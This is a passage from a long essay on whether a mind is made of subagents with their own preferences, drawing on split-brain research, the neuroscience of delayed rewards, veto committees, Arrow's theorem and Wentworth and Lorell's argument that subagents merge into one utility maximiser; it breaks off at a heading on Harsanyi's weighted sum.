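Parts of Korsgaard's argument can be used to defend the view that subagents have preferences. She compares the brain's two hemispheres to a married couple and to parties who have to reach a unanimous decision, and such parties usually want something before they start to negotiate. She also grants that "there are agents of different sizes in the world", since groups become agents when they adopt procedures for settling conflicts. This suggests that there could also be agents smaller than a person. She replies that, with present technology, the human body is the basic unit of action. That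 is a good reason to deny that Work acts, but a weaker reason to deny that it has preferences, since a member of a parliament can prefer one bill to another without being able to pass either alone.

Garnett doubts that agents need to be unified in Korsgaard's demanding sense. Unified and disunified agents might both be agents, just as agile and clumsy ones are. The constitutions of republics deliberately separate powers, and nobody considers them defective for it. Korsgaard's own example of disunity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes for a walk to clear his head, stops at a bookshop for an interesting title, and meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having studied, bought the book or drunk the beer. Garnett points out that Jeremy follows one principle all evening, which is to do whatever he most wants at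 the time. An admirable person with three worthwhile projects could have had the same evening through bad luck.

A person has to act with one body and so does one thing at a time, but this doesn't guarantee that a single stable preference ranking determines what Jeremy or anyone else does.

### One planner with changing goals

Another possible explanation of inner conflict like Jeremy's is that a person has one planning system, which serves one goal after another. This explanation doesn't depend on the meaning of "prefer". Hunger, fatigue and ambition can all motivate a person at once, and much of the mind's processing is unconscious. But imagining several outcomes, comparing them and working out a series of steps may require machinery that can handle only one such job at a time. If so, a mind has many goals but one planner, and calling the goals "agents" credits them with an ability to plan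 that only the whole system has.

This explanation can account even for people who plot against themselves. At nine in the evening the writer gives her phone to a flatmate so that she can't waste the night on it. At midnight she remembers the old phone in a drawer and charges it. She was planning for the draft at nine and for amusement at midnight, so she never had to make two plans at once, even though the episode looks like a contest between two schemers and resembles the successive selves that the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes. The same may be true of Minsky's night. He had a fantasy about a rival while the theory was still his goal, and he could have learned long before that night that anger kept him awake.

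Brain imaging once seemed to support the idea that an impatient system and a patient one compete for control. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), McClure, Laibson and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, with sums from $5 to $40 and delays of up to six weeks. Regions linked to the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. When people chose the later reward, this second group of regions was more active relative to the first.

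Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, used a different design, in which one option was always $20 immediately and only the other changed, from $20.25 to $110 after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. Any change in brain activity from one choice to the next therefore had to come from the delayed reward. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to work out how much each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with that value. These included the regions that were supposed to respond only to immediate rewards. The result also suggests that the regions in the earlier study may have been more active when one option was immediate because they track value in general, and people value money more when they can have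 it today.

In a follow-up published in 2010, Kable and Glimcher moved both rewards at least 60 days into the future. If a special system for immediate rewards caused impatience, the delay should have made people more patient, but it didn't. They still seemed to favour whichever reward came soonest.

The lateral prefrontal cortex does affect choices between immediate and delayed rewards, however. Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, temporarily disrupted it with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate rewards more often, but it didn't change how attractive they rated the immediate and delayed rewards. This fits one person who sometimes fails to act on a single valuation better than it fits two subagents that value the rewards differently.

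The evidence is against an impatient valuer and a patient one in those particular regions. It is weaker evidence about how many agents there are. A single value signal might combine many separate demands, as an election result combines many votes. And even if researchers had found two valuation systems, both could have supplied information to one planner.

### Two hemispheres in one head

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review written jointly by researchers who disagree about these patients, describes a famous demonstration with a patient called Joe. An experimenter flashed the word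 "Texas" on Joe's left, where only the right half of his brain would receive it. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he had no idea why. In another experiment, Joe guessed aloud at a digit flashed on the left, and his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he got it right.

One agent seems to have known the digit and helped another to guess it, but Joe might instead have known the answer and struggled to say it. Bennett and Hacker object that saying one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen only redescribes the strange behaviour. They think the cut and the division of labour between the hemispheres explain part of the behaviour, and that attributing knowledge to the hemispheres adds nothing to the explanation.

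Other findings about split-brain patients fit badly with the idea of two isolated agents. The patients generally behave normally around other people and report feeling unchanged. All those tested can tell when and where a stimulus appears anywhere in view, and can report it with either hand or in speech. De Haan and colleagues also summarise matching tests that Yair Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. A split-brain patient was better at matching pictures on the left side of the visual field, and much better at matching pictures to words on the right, whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. If only the right hemisphere had seen the pictures on the left, and it controlled only the left hand, the left hand should have done better with them.

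The reviewers conclude that perception in these patients is largely split, while control of action stays unified under certain conditions. They don't agree on why. Signals may travel through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact, or each hemisphere may have some control over both arms. The hemispheres may also cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In Korsgaard's example, the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, and the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. There could be two agents who have learned to coordinate, or one agent who receives unintegrated information, as when a film's sound is out of sync with its picture.

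Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, conclude that automatic processes are divided in split-brain patients while conscious ones stay unified. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) proposes instead that the conscious mind only appears unified, even when the corpus callosum is intact.

A recent study shows how little connection the hemispheres need to work together. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, the experimenter touched one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same finger, sometimes on the same hand and sometimes on the other. Patients counted as disconnected on a task if they did better than chance when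 one hemisphere could do everything, but no better than chance when information had to cross. The three patients with complete cuts showed this pattern. The researchers expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because the fibres he still had mostly connect visual areas, but he passed all of them. He was first tested about six years after surgery, so his brain had had time to reorganise.

The study measures how well information crosses between the hemispheres, but it doesn't establish how many agents the hemispheres contain. The same is true of most split-brain research. Nearly all the tasks test what a patient saw or felt, and hardly any test what either hemisphere wants. This matters because someone could have two separate stores of information and one set of preferences. The closest thing to a conflict of wants is the "alien hand", which moves outside the speaking patient's control and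 may appear soon after surgery. But a hand that moves by itself might be carrying out a competing preference or might simply be out of control.

### Telling competing goals from competing agents

de Haan and colleagues suggest a test that comes closer to the question. A split-brain patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity. Researchers would then use brain imaging to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres each made their own choices, they would be unlikely to match every time.

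A more informative test for preferences would offer each hemisphere a series of trades, such as a better meal for less music. If both hemispheres accepted and refused trades equally consistently, but at different rates of exchange, that would be good evidence of two rankings in one head. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because two random number generators would also disagree, and neither prefers anything. Two agents who had spent their lives in the same body might well like the same things, so the hemispheres could also agree and still have separate preferences.

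The one-planner account makes a prediction that could be tested in an ordinary brain, even though nobody can question the parts of such a brain separately. It predicts that a goal that isn't directing the planner can still make bed look inviting or trigger a trick that has worked before, but can't produce a new trick. An experimenter could fully occupy someone's planning with a hard task that serves one goal, then put a new obstacle in the way of another goal, which she could get round only by taking several unfamiliar steps. If she began to take the right steps without doing any worse on the task, something in her other than the occupied planner would have worked them out. If she began only after turning her attention to the obstacle, or did worse on the task each time she made progress, one planner switching between the two goals would be enough to explain the result.

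## The view that a mind of subagents is a committee with no single ranking

Someone can accept that the parts of a mind have preferences and still doubt that the whole does. If Work and Sleep each rank the writer's options and neither can overrule the other, the writer may have no ranking of her own. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, made this argument mathematically in a 2019 LessWrong essay, but he later came to doubt that such an agent would stay divided.

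### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

Wentworth imagines an agent that will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and will trade either of those for a pizza with both. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms, or mushrooms for pepperoni.

No utility function over toppings describes this agent, because its preferences are incomplete. It doesn't prefer either topping to the other, and it isn't indifferent, since it won't switch even if offered a penny. We could still number the pizzas so that every trade the agent accepts raises the number, say 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But swapping the 1 and the 2 would work just as well, and either numbering wrongly implies that the agent prefers one topping, when in fact it keeps whichever it already has.

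Nobody can take this agent's money the way the dealer took the stamp collector's, even though the agent may look irrational. That trick needs a circle of trades, and every trade this agent accepts moves it from cheese towards both toppings, with no way back. Its refusal to swap when it has no preference also protects it. Suppose it has a pepperoni pizza with a free drink, which it prefers to pepperoni alone, and it ranks neither of these against mushroom. An agent that swapped freely between unranked options might trade the pepperoni and the drink for mushroom, then trade mushroom for pepperoni alone, and so lose the drink for nothing. Wentworth's agent avoids this loss by refusing the first swap.

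### Reproducing the agent with a veto committee

A veto committee is a group that changes its current state only if no member objects. Two members are enough to reproduce the pizza agent. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
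| Both | 1 | 1 |

Moving from cheese to pepperoni helps one member and doesn't hurt the other, so neither objects. The pepperoni member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse, so the committee has no utility function even though each member has one.

The same method works for any finite set of options, as long as the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Take two options, A and B, that the agent doesn't rank. We can list all the options in two orders that both respect every preference the agent has, one with A above B and the other with B above A. Each list becomes the ranking of one committee member. Together, these two members will block any swap between A and B, but neither will block a trade that the agent wants. If we do this for every unranked pair, we get a committee that behaves exactly like the agent.

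That committee is usually larger than it needs to be. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members that will work. We can picture each option as a point, with one axis for each member's utility. The committee moves to a new point only if that point is at least as far along every axis. The pizzas fit on a sheet of paper, with cheese at the bottom left and both toppings at the top right. They don't fit on a line, because any two points on a line are either ranked or in the same place, so their order dimension is 2. If the agent treated olives the same way, there would be eight possible pizzas and the committee would need three members. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

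However, the order dimension doesn't count the agent's desires. Suppose the only pizzas are pepperoni, mushroom and olive, and the agent refuses every swap between them. Two members are still enough, and would be even with a hundred toppings, because one can rank the pizzas in any order and the other can rank them in reverse, so that they disagree about every pair. The agent's behaviour also doesn't determine what the members want. The original pizza agent would accept and refuse the same trades if its members both liked both toppings but disagreed about which is better.

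### Preferences that depend on the past

Wentworth thinks committees matter because real systems often have a hidden state, which changes with their history and affects what they do next. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. No single ranking of cities fits both preferences. The contradiction disappears if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. But she can't trade one past for another, so she has no preference between those two states. A veto committee can represent this missing preference.

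Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit. As prices move, some traders get richer and others poorer, so the market as a whole may hold different assets even if prices return to where they started. The traders will never agree to undo the change in their wealth, because some of them would lose. Wentworth therefore treats the market as a veto committee with no utility function of its own.

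What people do also depends heavily on their history, and Wentworth hypothesises that they too behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers. This would explain why the writer is still at her desk at two in the morning. Work vetoes going to bed while she is at her desk, but Sleep would have vetoed getting up if she had lain down at ten. If he is right, then contrary to the choice-based account, it is a mistake to infer from her staying at the desk that she prefers it.

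One reader of the essay objected that people who talk about subagents usually mean something more substantial than gaps in a ranking. Wentworth replied that avoiding circular trades is a demanding condition that most possible systems would fail. He conjectured that evolution would meet it most easily by building real subagents, because a committee avoids circles however evolution rearranges its members. But a simpler explanation for a person's reluctance to switch is that she has one ranking and finds any change a nuisance. In that case she will turn down small improvements of every kind, whereas a veto committee will accept any improvement, however small, that no member minds. If the writer won't leave her desk for bed but readily swaps her chair for a slightly better one, she is behaving more like a committee.

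### Committees and gambles

Wentworth's argument covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, but economists had already studied gambles. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without completeness, which Aumann considered perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. In this version, a preferred gamble gets a higher number, but, as with a weak utility function, a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference.

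A set of utility functions avoids this problem. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, and a person's preferences over gambles are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity but may be incomplete. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If one function is enough, her preferences are complete. Danan's *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022) credits this result to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004). Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended it to many cases with infinitely many outcomes, but it fails in some.

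For example, suppose finishing tonight is worth 1 to Work, the nap 0.6 and sleeping until morning 0, while to Sleep they are worth 0, 0.7 and 1. Work and Sleep disagree about every pair, so the writer doesn't rank any of the three options. If she is offered a coin toss between finishing tonight and sleeping until morning, the toss is worth 0.5 to each subagent, and both would get more from the nap. So the writer as a whole prefers the nap to the toss, even though she doesn't prefer it to either of the toss's outcomes. We couldn't discover this preference by offering her only guaranteed outcomes.

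We can't use this theorem to count her subagents either. We could add a member whose utilities are the average of Work's and Sleep's. It would approve anything they both approved, so the committee would behave as before, and we could add any number of such members. Danan also lists explanations of incomplete preferences that don't involve subagents, such as a person's uncertainty about her own tastes.

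Requiring unanimity also leaves some decisions unmade. *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (Doyle and Wellman, 1991) discusses a version of Buridan's ass in which a hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, but the hay is nearer than the apples. If the donkey waits for a food that is better on both counts, it starves. A veto committee that accepted the first change nobody objected to would survive, but it would eat whichever food it considered first.

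Danan describes a two-stage procedure for groups with this problem. The group follows unanimous preferences where there are any, and otherwise uses a rule that always gives an answer, such as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. Under that rule, the writer would take the nap, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the other two options each have a lowest score of 0. But the rule compares Work's scores with Sleep's, and separate utility functions don't share a scale.

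### Majority voting inside one head

A committee would not need a shared scale to vote. Suppose the writer judges her three options by how soon the draft will be ready, how good it will be, and how rested she will feel. She thinks the draft will be best if she naps, because she will be fresh and still remember her train of thought, and worst if she carries on exhausted. A full night in bed would be the most restful option. A nap would be the least restful, because it would break up her night, while finishing first would leave her a few hours of unbroken sleep.

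| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Finish tonight | Nap | Sleep until morning |
| Quality | Nap | Sleep until morning | Finish tonight |
| Rest | Sleep until morning | Finish tonight | Nap |

Finishing tonight beats napping on speed and rest. Napping beats sleeping until morning on speed and quality. But sleeping until morning beats finishing tonight on quality and rest. Each criterion ranks the three options consistently, yet majority voting among the criteria produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that this can happen.

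Her choice now depends on the order in which she compares her options. If she compares finishing with napping first, finishing wins and then loses to sleeping, so she goes to bed. If she compares napping with sleeping first, napping wins and then loses to finishing, so she keeps working. A veto committee with the same three criteria would leave her with whichever option she started with. Majority voting picks a winner from every pair, but a dealer could lead her around the circle of options and charge her for each swap.

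In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) looked for such circles by asking 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, with no ties allowed. Partner A was the most intelligent, followed by B and then C. In beauty the order was B, C, A, and in wealth it was C, A, B. Seventeen students, or 27 percent, chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as they would if they always picked the partner who was better in two of the three respects.

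Chance could explain the number of circles. There are eight ways to make three choices between pairs, and two of them are circles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce 15 or 16 circles on average. But random circles would go in each direction about equally often, whereas all 17 of these students went in the direction that majority voting predicts. The chance of 17 random circles all going that way is less than one in 100,000. The other 45 students didn't go in circles, perhaps because many of them cared about one quality more than the other two combined.

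Other researchers suspected that people who give circular answers are mostly being careless. In a 1957 study by the sociologist Arnold Rose, 74 students compared every pair of crimes from a list of 13 and judged which was more serious. All but three gave some circular answers, but when they repeated the task two months later, more than 90 percent of their original circles didn't recur. Rose concluded that people hardly ever have truly circular preferences. Carelessness doesn't explain why the circles in the marriage experiment all went the same way, but Rose's study shows why it's important to ask the same person more than once.

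In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models that require transitive preferences with four that allow preferences to go in circles, and all four transitive models explained the choices better.

Some gambles do produce circles, though. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for this purpose and found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choices. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. The first has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third, and the third against the first. Someone who always chooses the lottery in each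 pair that is likelier to pay more will go in a circle. She is following a single rule, so circular choices don't by themselves show that several subagents are voting.

### Arrow's theorem and the single reasoner

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, so perhaps the writer could find a better one. In work published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has to give up something. Doyle and Wellman describe his conditions roughly as follows:

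| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective rationality | Whatever rankings the members have, the rule combines them into a transitive ranking | Majority voting |
| Pareto principle | If some member prefers A to B and no member prefers B to A, the group prefers A to B | Using a ranking fixed in advance, whatever the members want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B | Giving points for first, second and third place |
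| No dictator | No member gets its way regardless of the others | Always following one member |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and all the rankings are complete.

The points system shows how a rule can break independence. If the writer gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, all three of her options score 3. If she then learns that sleeping until morning is no longer an option, finishing beats napping on two of the three criteria. The group's ranking of finishing and napping has changed, even though every criterion still ranks them in the same order as before.

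The writer's three criteria also help to show why the theorem is true. Suppose the overall ranking follows speed and quality whenever they agree. In the table, both rank napping above sleeping, so the overall ranking must too. If it also ranks finishing above sleeping, it follows speed against quality and rest, which both rank sleeping above finishing. If it doesn't, it ranks sleeping at least as high as finishing. Since napping ranks above sleeping, it must then rank above finishing too. But in that case the overall ranking follows quality against speed and rest, which both rank finishing above napping.

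By independence, this victory can't depend on where any criterion ranks the remaining option. A further argument extends the winner's power from this pair of options to every pair. So any group of two or more criteria that always decides the outcome when its members agree contains a smaller group that does too. By the Pareto principle, the full set of criteria is such a group. We can therefore start with the full set and keep shrinking it until only one criterion is left, which is a dictator.

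Doyle and Wellman apply the theorem to default reasoning, in which a person or a program draws conclusions from rules of thumb. For example, Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two rules conflict for Richard Nixon, who was both. Doyle and Wellman treat each rule as a voter that ranks possible states of belief, much as Doyle treated attitudes as agents. Even such simple rules can produce rankings as awkward as the writer's. Doyle and Wellman prove that six rules of a standard kind are enough to express all six ways of strictly ranking three states of belief.

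They also extend the result to incomplete rankings. They add a condition that if any criterion compares two options, the overall ranking must compare them too, even if only as equally good. No rule can meet this condition along with Arrow's four. Wentworth's veto committee avoids this impossibility because it leaves conflicts unresolved. To resolve every conflict among some set of three or more options while still meeting Arrow's first three conditions, the committee would have to give one member control over that whole set.

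Once one criterion is a dictator, the others matter only where it is indifferent. Doyle and Wellman compare this to a hierarchy of courts, and consider it too rigid because a criterion can't be overruled even if every criterion below it disagrees. Giving different criteria authority over different choices doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting preferences can still form a circle. Suppose speed alone decides that A is better than B, rest alone decides that C is better than D, and every criterion ranks B above C and D above A. Then A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Amartya Sen discovered this problem in groups whose members each have the final say over their own affairs.

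Arrow's theorem applies only if the parts supply only rankings. If we could measure how strongly each part favoured each option on a shared scale, we could add up the scores and rank the options by their totals, which would rule out cycles. Doyle and Wellman doubt that the designers of reasoning programs would be willing to supply such numbers. But they admit that this way around the theorem is harder to rule out for minds, since some models of the mind, such as neural networks, already use numerical quantities. The value signal that Kable and Glimcher found in the brain might provide a shared scale, although they studied only choices about money.

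A mind could also avoid circles if its criteria conflicted only in certain ways. Majority voting produces no circles when the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Suppose the writer didn't mind a broken night, so that napping was more restful than finishing first. The criterion of rest would then rank sleeping highest, napping next and finishing lowest. Napping would beat both of the other options, so there would be no circle. Doyle and Wellman therefore don't conclude that a society of subagents can never be rational as a whole.

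### How many selves it takes to explain a choice

A more general objection is that enough selves can explain any behaviour, so the explanation predicts nothing. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) make this objection precise in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They consider a person who chooses one option from every possible set drawn from a list of N options. We can think of her as having several selves, each with its own ranking, that take turns choosing. The selves explain her behaviour if each of her choices is the best available option according to at least one of them.

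N selves are always enough, because we can invent one for each option and say that it was in charge whenever she chose that option. N − 1 are also enough. Suppose she doesn't choose option B when everything is available. For each other option, we invent a self that ranks that option first and B second. Whenever she chooses something other than B, we can say that the self that ranks it first was in charge. Whenever she chooses B, some other option must have been missing, and the self that ranks the missing option first would choose B.

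Two selves can therefore explain any pattern of choices among three options. Suppose the writer follows the majority of her criteria when she compares two options, and takes the nap when all three are available. We could explain this with one self that ranks nap first, finish second and sleep third, and another that ranks them in the reverse order. These selves fit all her choices but play no part in how she decides.

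Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost every possible pattern of choices needs N − 1 selves when N is large. They conclude that an explanation with many selves is not very informative, but that one with only a few can be meaningful. In one of their examples, which comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Frog's legs on the menu may be a sign that the kitchen cooks good steak.

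Counting selves can also be misleading. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is following a simple rule, but explaining her choices among N slices takes log₂ N selves, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and ten for a thousand. A voter who always chooses the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs even more selves, at least 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposing motives, which she balances every time, might explain this voter better. Their method excludes that explanation because it attributes each choice to a single self.

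Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study models in which every decision combines the preferences of all the selves. They find that, unless the researcher limits the number of selves, such a model typically rules out no pattern of choice, even if the researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine. An early draft, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), relates the number of selves to how often a person violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the diner does when frog's legs make her switch to steak. For a broad class of combining rules, Ambrus and Rozen show that five selves per violation are generally enough to explain the person's choices.

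Wentworth's committee has a similar weakness. No committee, however large, can reproduce a true circle of trades, but we can always get rid of a circle by adding hidden states. Suppose the writer pays a little to move from her desk to her bed, a little more to move to the sofa, and more again to return to her desk. If we say that being at the desk at the end is a different state from being there at the start, a committee could explain everything she did. To make the theory testable, we have to decide beforehand which differences in her history count as differences in state.

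The other multiple-self models become testable if we limit the number of selves or specify how they take part. Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information about the number of selves. This is easy for a household but hard for a brain, though for a split-brain patient we could start by trying two, one for each hemisphere.

*Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004) instead proposes models that apply a fixed set of criteria in a fixed order. In the simplest version, a person uses one criterion to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. If the writer picks the nap over finishing and over sleeping when offered each pair alone, this model predicts that she will pick it when all three are available, because neither alternative can eliminate the nap from the shortlist or beat it in the final choice. Choosing to finish instead would refute the model, whereas a model with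 two unrestricted selves could easily explain her choices.

In a doctoral thesis, Petralia develops a model in which the most noticeable option on the menu determines which ranking a person uses. Numerical estimates show that the stricter version of the model excludes most possible patterns of choice. A theory of Work and Sleep could be testable in the same way if it specified what puts each in charge. For example, the theory might be that Work decides before midnight, Sleep decides afterwards, and each has a fixed ranking. If the writer faced the same options at eleven o'clock on two evenings and chose differently, that theory would be wrong.

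## The view that subagents will merge into one utility maximiser

No dealer can cheat Wentworth's veto committee, but its members can still miss out on good deals. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example with two traders, Alice and Bob, who can each veto any deal offered to the pair. In one deal, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. In another, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms, so Bob refuses. If they accepted both, Alice would have two extra peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as he started with. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, and both would be better off.

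Soares thinks that traders who were clever enough and wanted more goods would find a way to get those peppers, perhaps by agreeing beforehand to accept both deals. Their committee would then start to behave like a single agent. This argument persuaded Wentworth that the 2019 essay was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that subagents with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that turn them, in effect, into one utility maximiser.

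### A contract about pizza

In their example, John Wentworth and David Lorell have to share a pizza. They agree about the best and worst toppings but not about the ones in between:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and get a few chances to swap whatever they have for a randomly chosen one. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

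Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. John would sometimes end up with anchovy, and David would sometimes lose an anchovy pizza, but they would have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both want.

Whether they should both sign depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose the contract covers only the last offer of each evening. Without the contract, over a hundred evenings, they would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy on 10 and anchovy for pepperoni on 30. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain a lot, but David would lose so much anchovy that he would be worse off overall.

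Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain when the two sign, but they draw random numbers that give David only a one-in-three chance of giving up his. On average, 10 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore expect to eat anchovy as often as before, and to have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings.

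| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give up their vetoes | −10 | −20 | +30 | −10 | +50 |
| David gives up his with a chance of 1/3 (average result) | −10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

But they draw the numbers only once, so one of them will regret signing. If David keeps his veto, John loses 10 and David gains 20. If David has to give it up, he loses 10 and John gains 50. The contract therefore works only if neither can back out after the draw.

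### From contracts to a utility function

An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The tired writer's preferences are strongly incomplete if she prefers bed with breakfast to bed alone, but has no preference between her desk and either of them. Wentworth's original pizza agent didn't have strongly incomplete preferences, because it ranked pepperoni and mushroom against everything except each other. Adding a free drink to the pepperoni pizza made the agent's preferences strongly incomplete.

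Wentworth and Lorell first argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. The agent adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Both effects are smooth, so the agent can choose probabilities that leave C as common as before but turn some A into B, which it prefers. This assumes that the agent is offered the relevant swaps. For example, if nobody ever offers John and David pepperoni when they have anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return.

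They then show that an agent whose preferences aren't strongly incomplete already has a utility function. We start with each option in its own group, and merge two groups whenever the agent ranks no option in one against any option in the other. When we can't merge any more, any two groups have at least one ranked pair between them, say X in one group above Y in the other. Let Z be another option in Y's group. The agent has no preference between Y and Z. If it had none between X and Z either, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, so it must rank X and Z. It can't rank Z above X, because Z would then be above Y as well. So X is above everything in Y's group, and by the same reasoning everything in X's group is above everything in Y's. We can now number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

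If the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair ranks anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but doesn't rank those two against each other. Cheese gets a utility of 0, mushroom 1, anchovy and pepperoni 2, and sausage 3. David and John might still refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but Wentworth and Lorell think this makes no practical difference, because a utility maximiser might also need a small incentive to swap two equally good things.

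The last step of the argument combines these results. As long as an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, it has a reason to sign another contract. So only a utility maximiser's preferences can last, unless the members fail to agree on a contract.

That exception matters because members with vetoes can easily fail to agree. *A shutdown problem proposal* describes a machine made of two subagents that can each veto the machine's actions. One commenter points out that either subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it gets the share it wants. Members may also hide what they know. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only what the goods are worth to themselves, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, unless somebody else puts in money. John has a similar reason to exaggerate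 how much he dislikes anchovy.

### Gaps in the argument

Wentworth and Lorell don't present this as a rigorous proof, and they point out several gaps. One is that people can want a pizza in order to trade it. If many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John should be glad to get a mushroom pizza even though neither likes it much. The argument would then have to use the value of having each pizza, including what they could later get for it, and that value can change. A mushroom pizza is worth less when there is little time left to trade it, or when David and John learn there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. They would therefore need a contract that specifies how to respond to news, not just a fixed ranking of pizzas.

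Another gap is that David and John are inconsistently short-sighted. They ignore the future when they decide whether to swap, but think about it carefully when they write the contract. This would be odd in two people, but it makes more sense in subagents whose preferences are set in advance. A designer or evolution could produce short-sighted subagents whose preferences already fit together as if they had signed a contract.

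The argument also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no lottery that looks good to both, although they could bet with each other instead.

Real markets are some evidence against the argument, since most economists think that most markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if this is true, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But the contracts may be missing because they cost too much to write and enforce. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up available gains, and claims only that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't. Work and Sleep could fail to merge because neither is clever enough to negotiate.

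### Harsanyi's weighted sum

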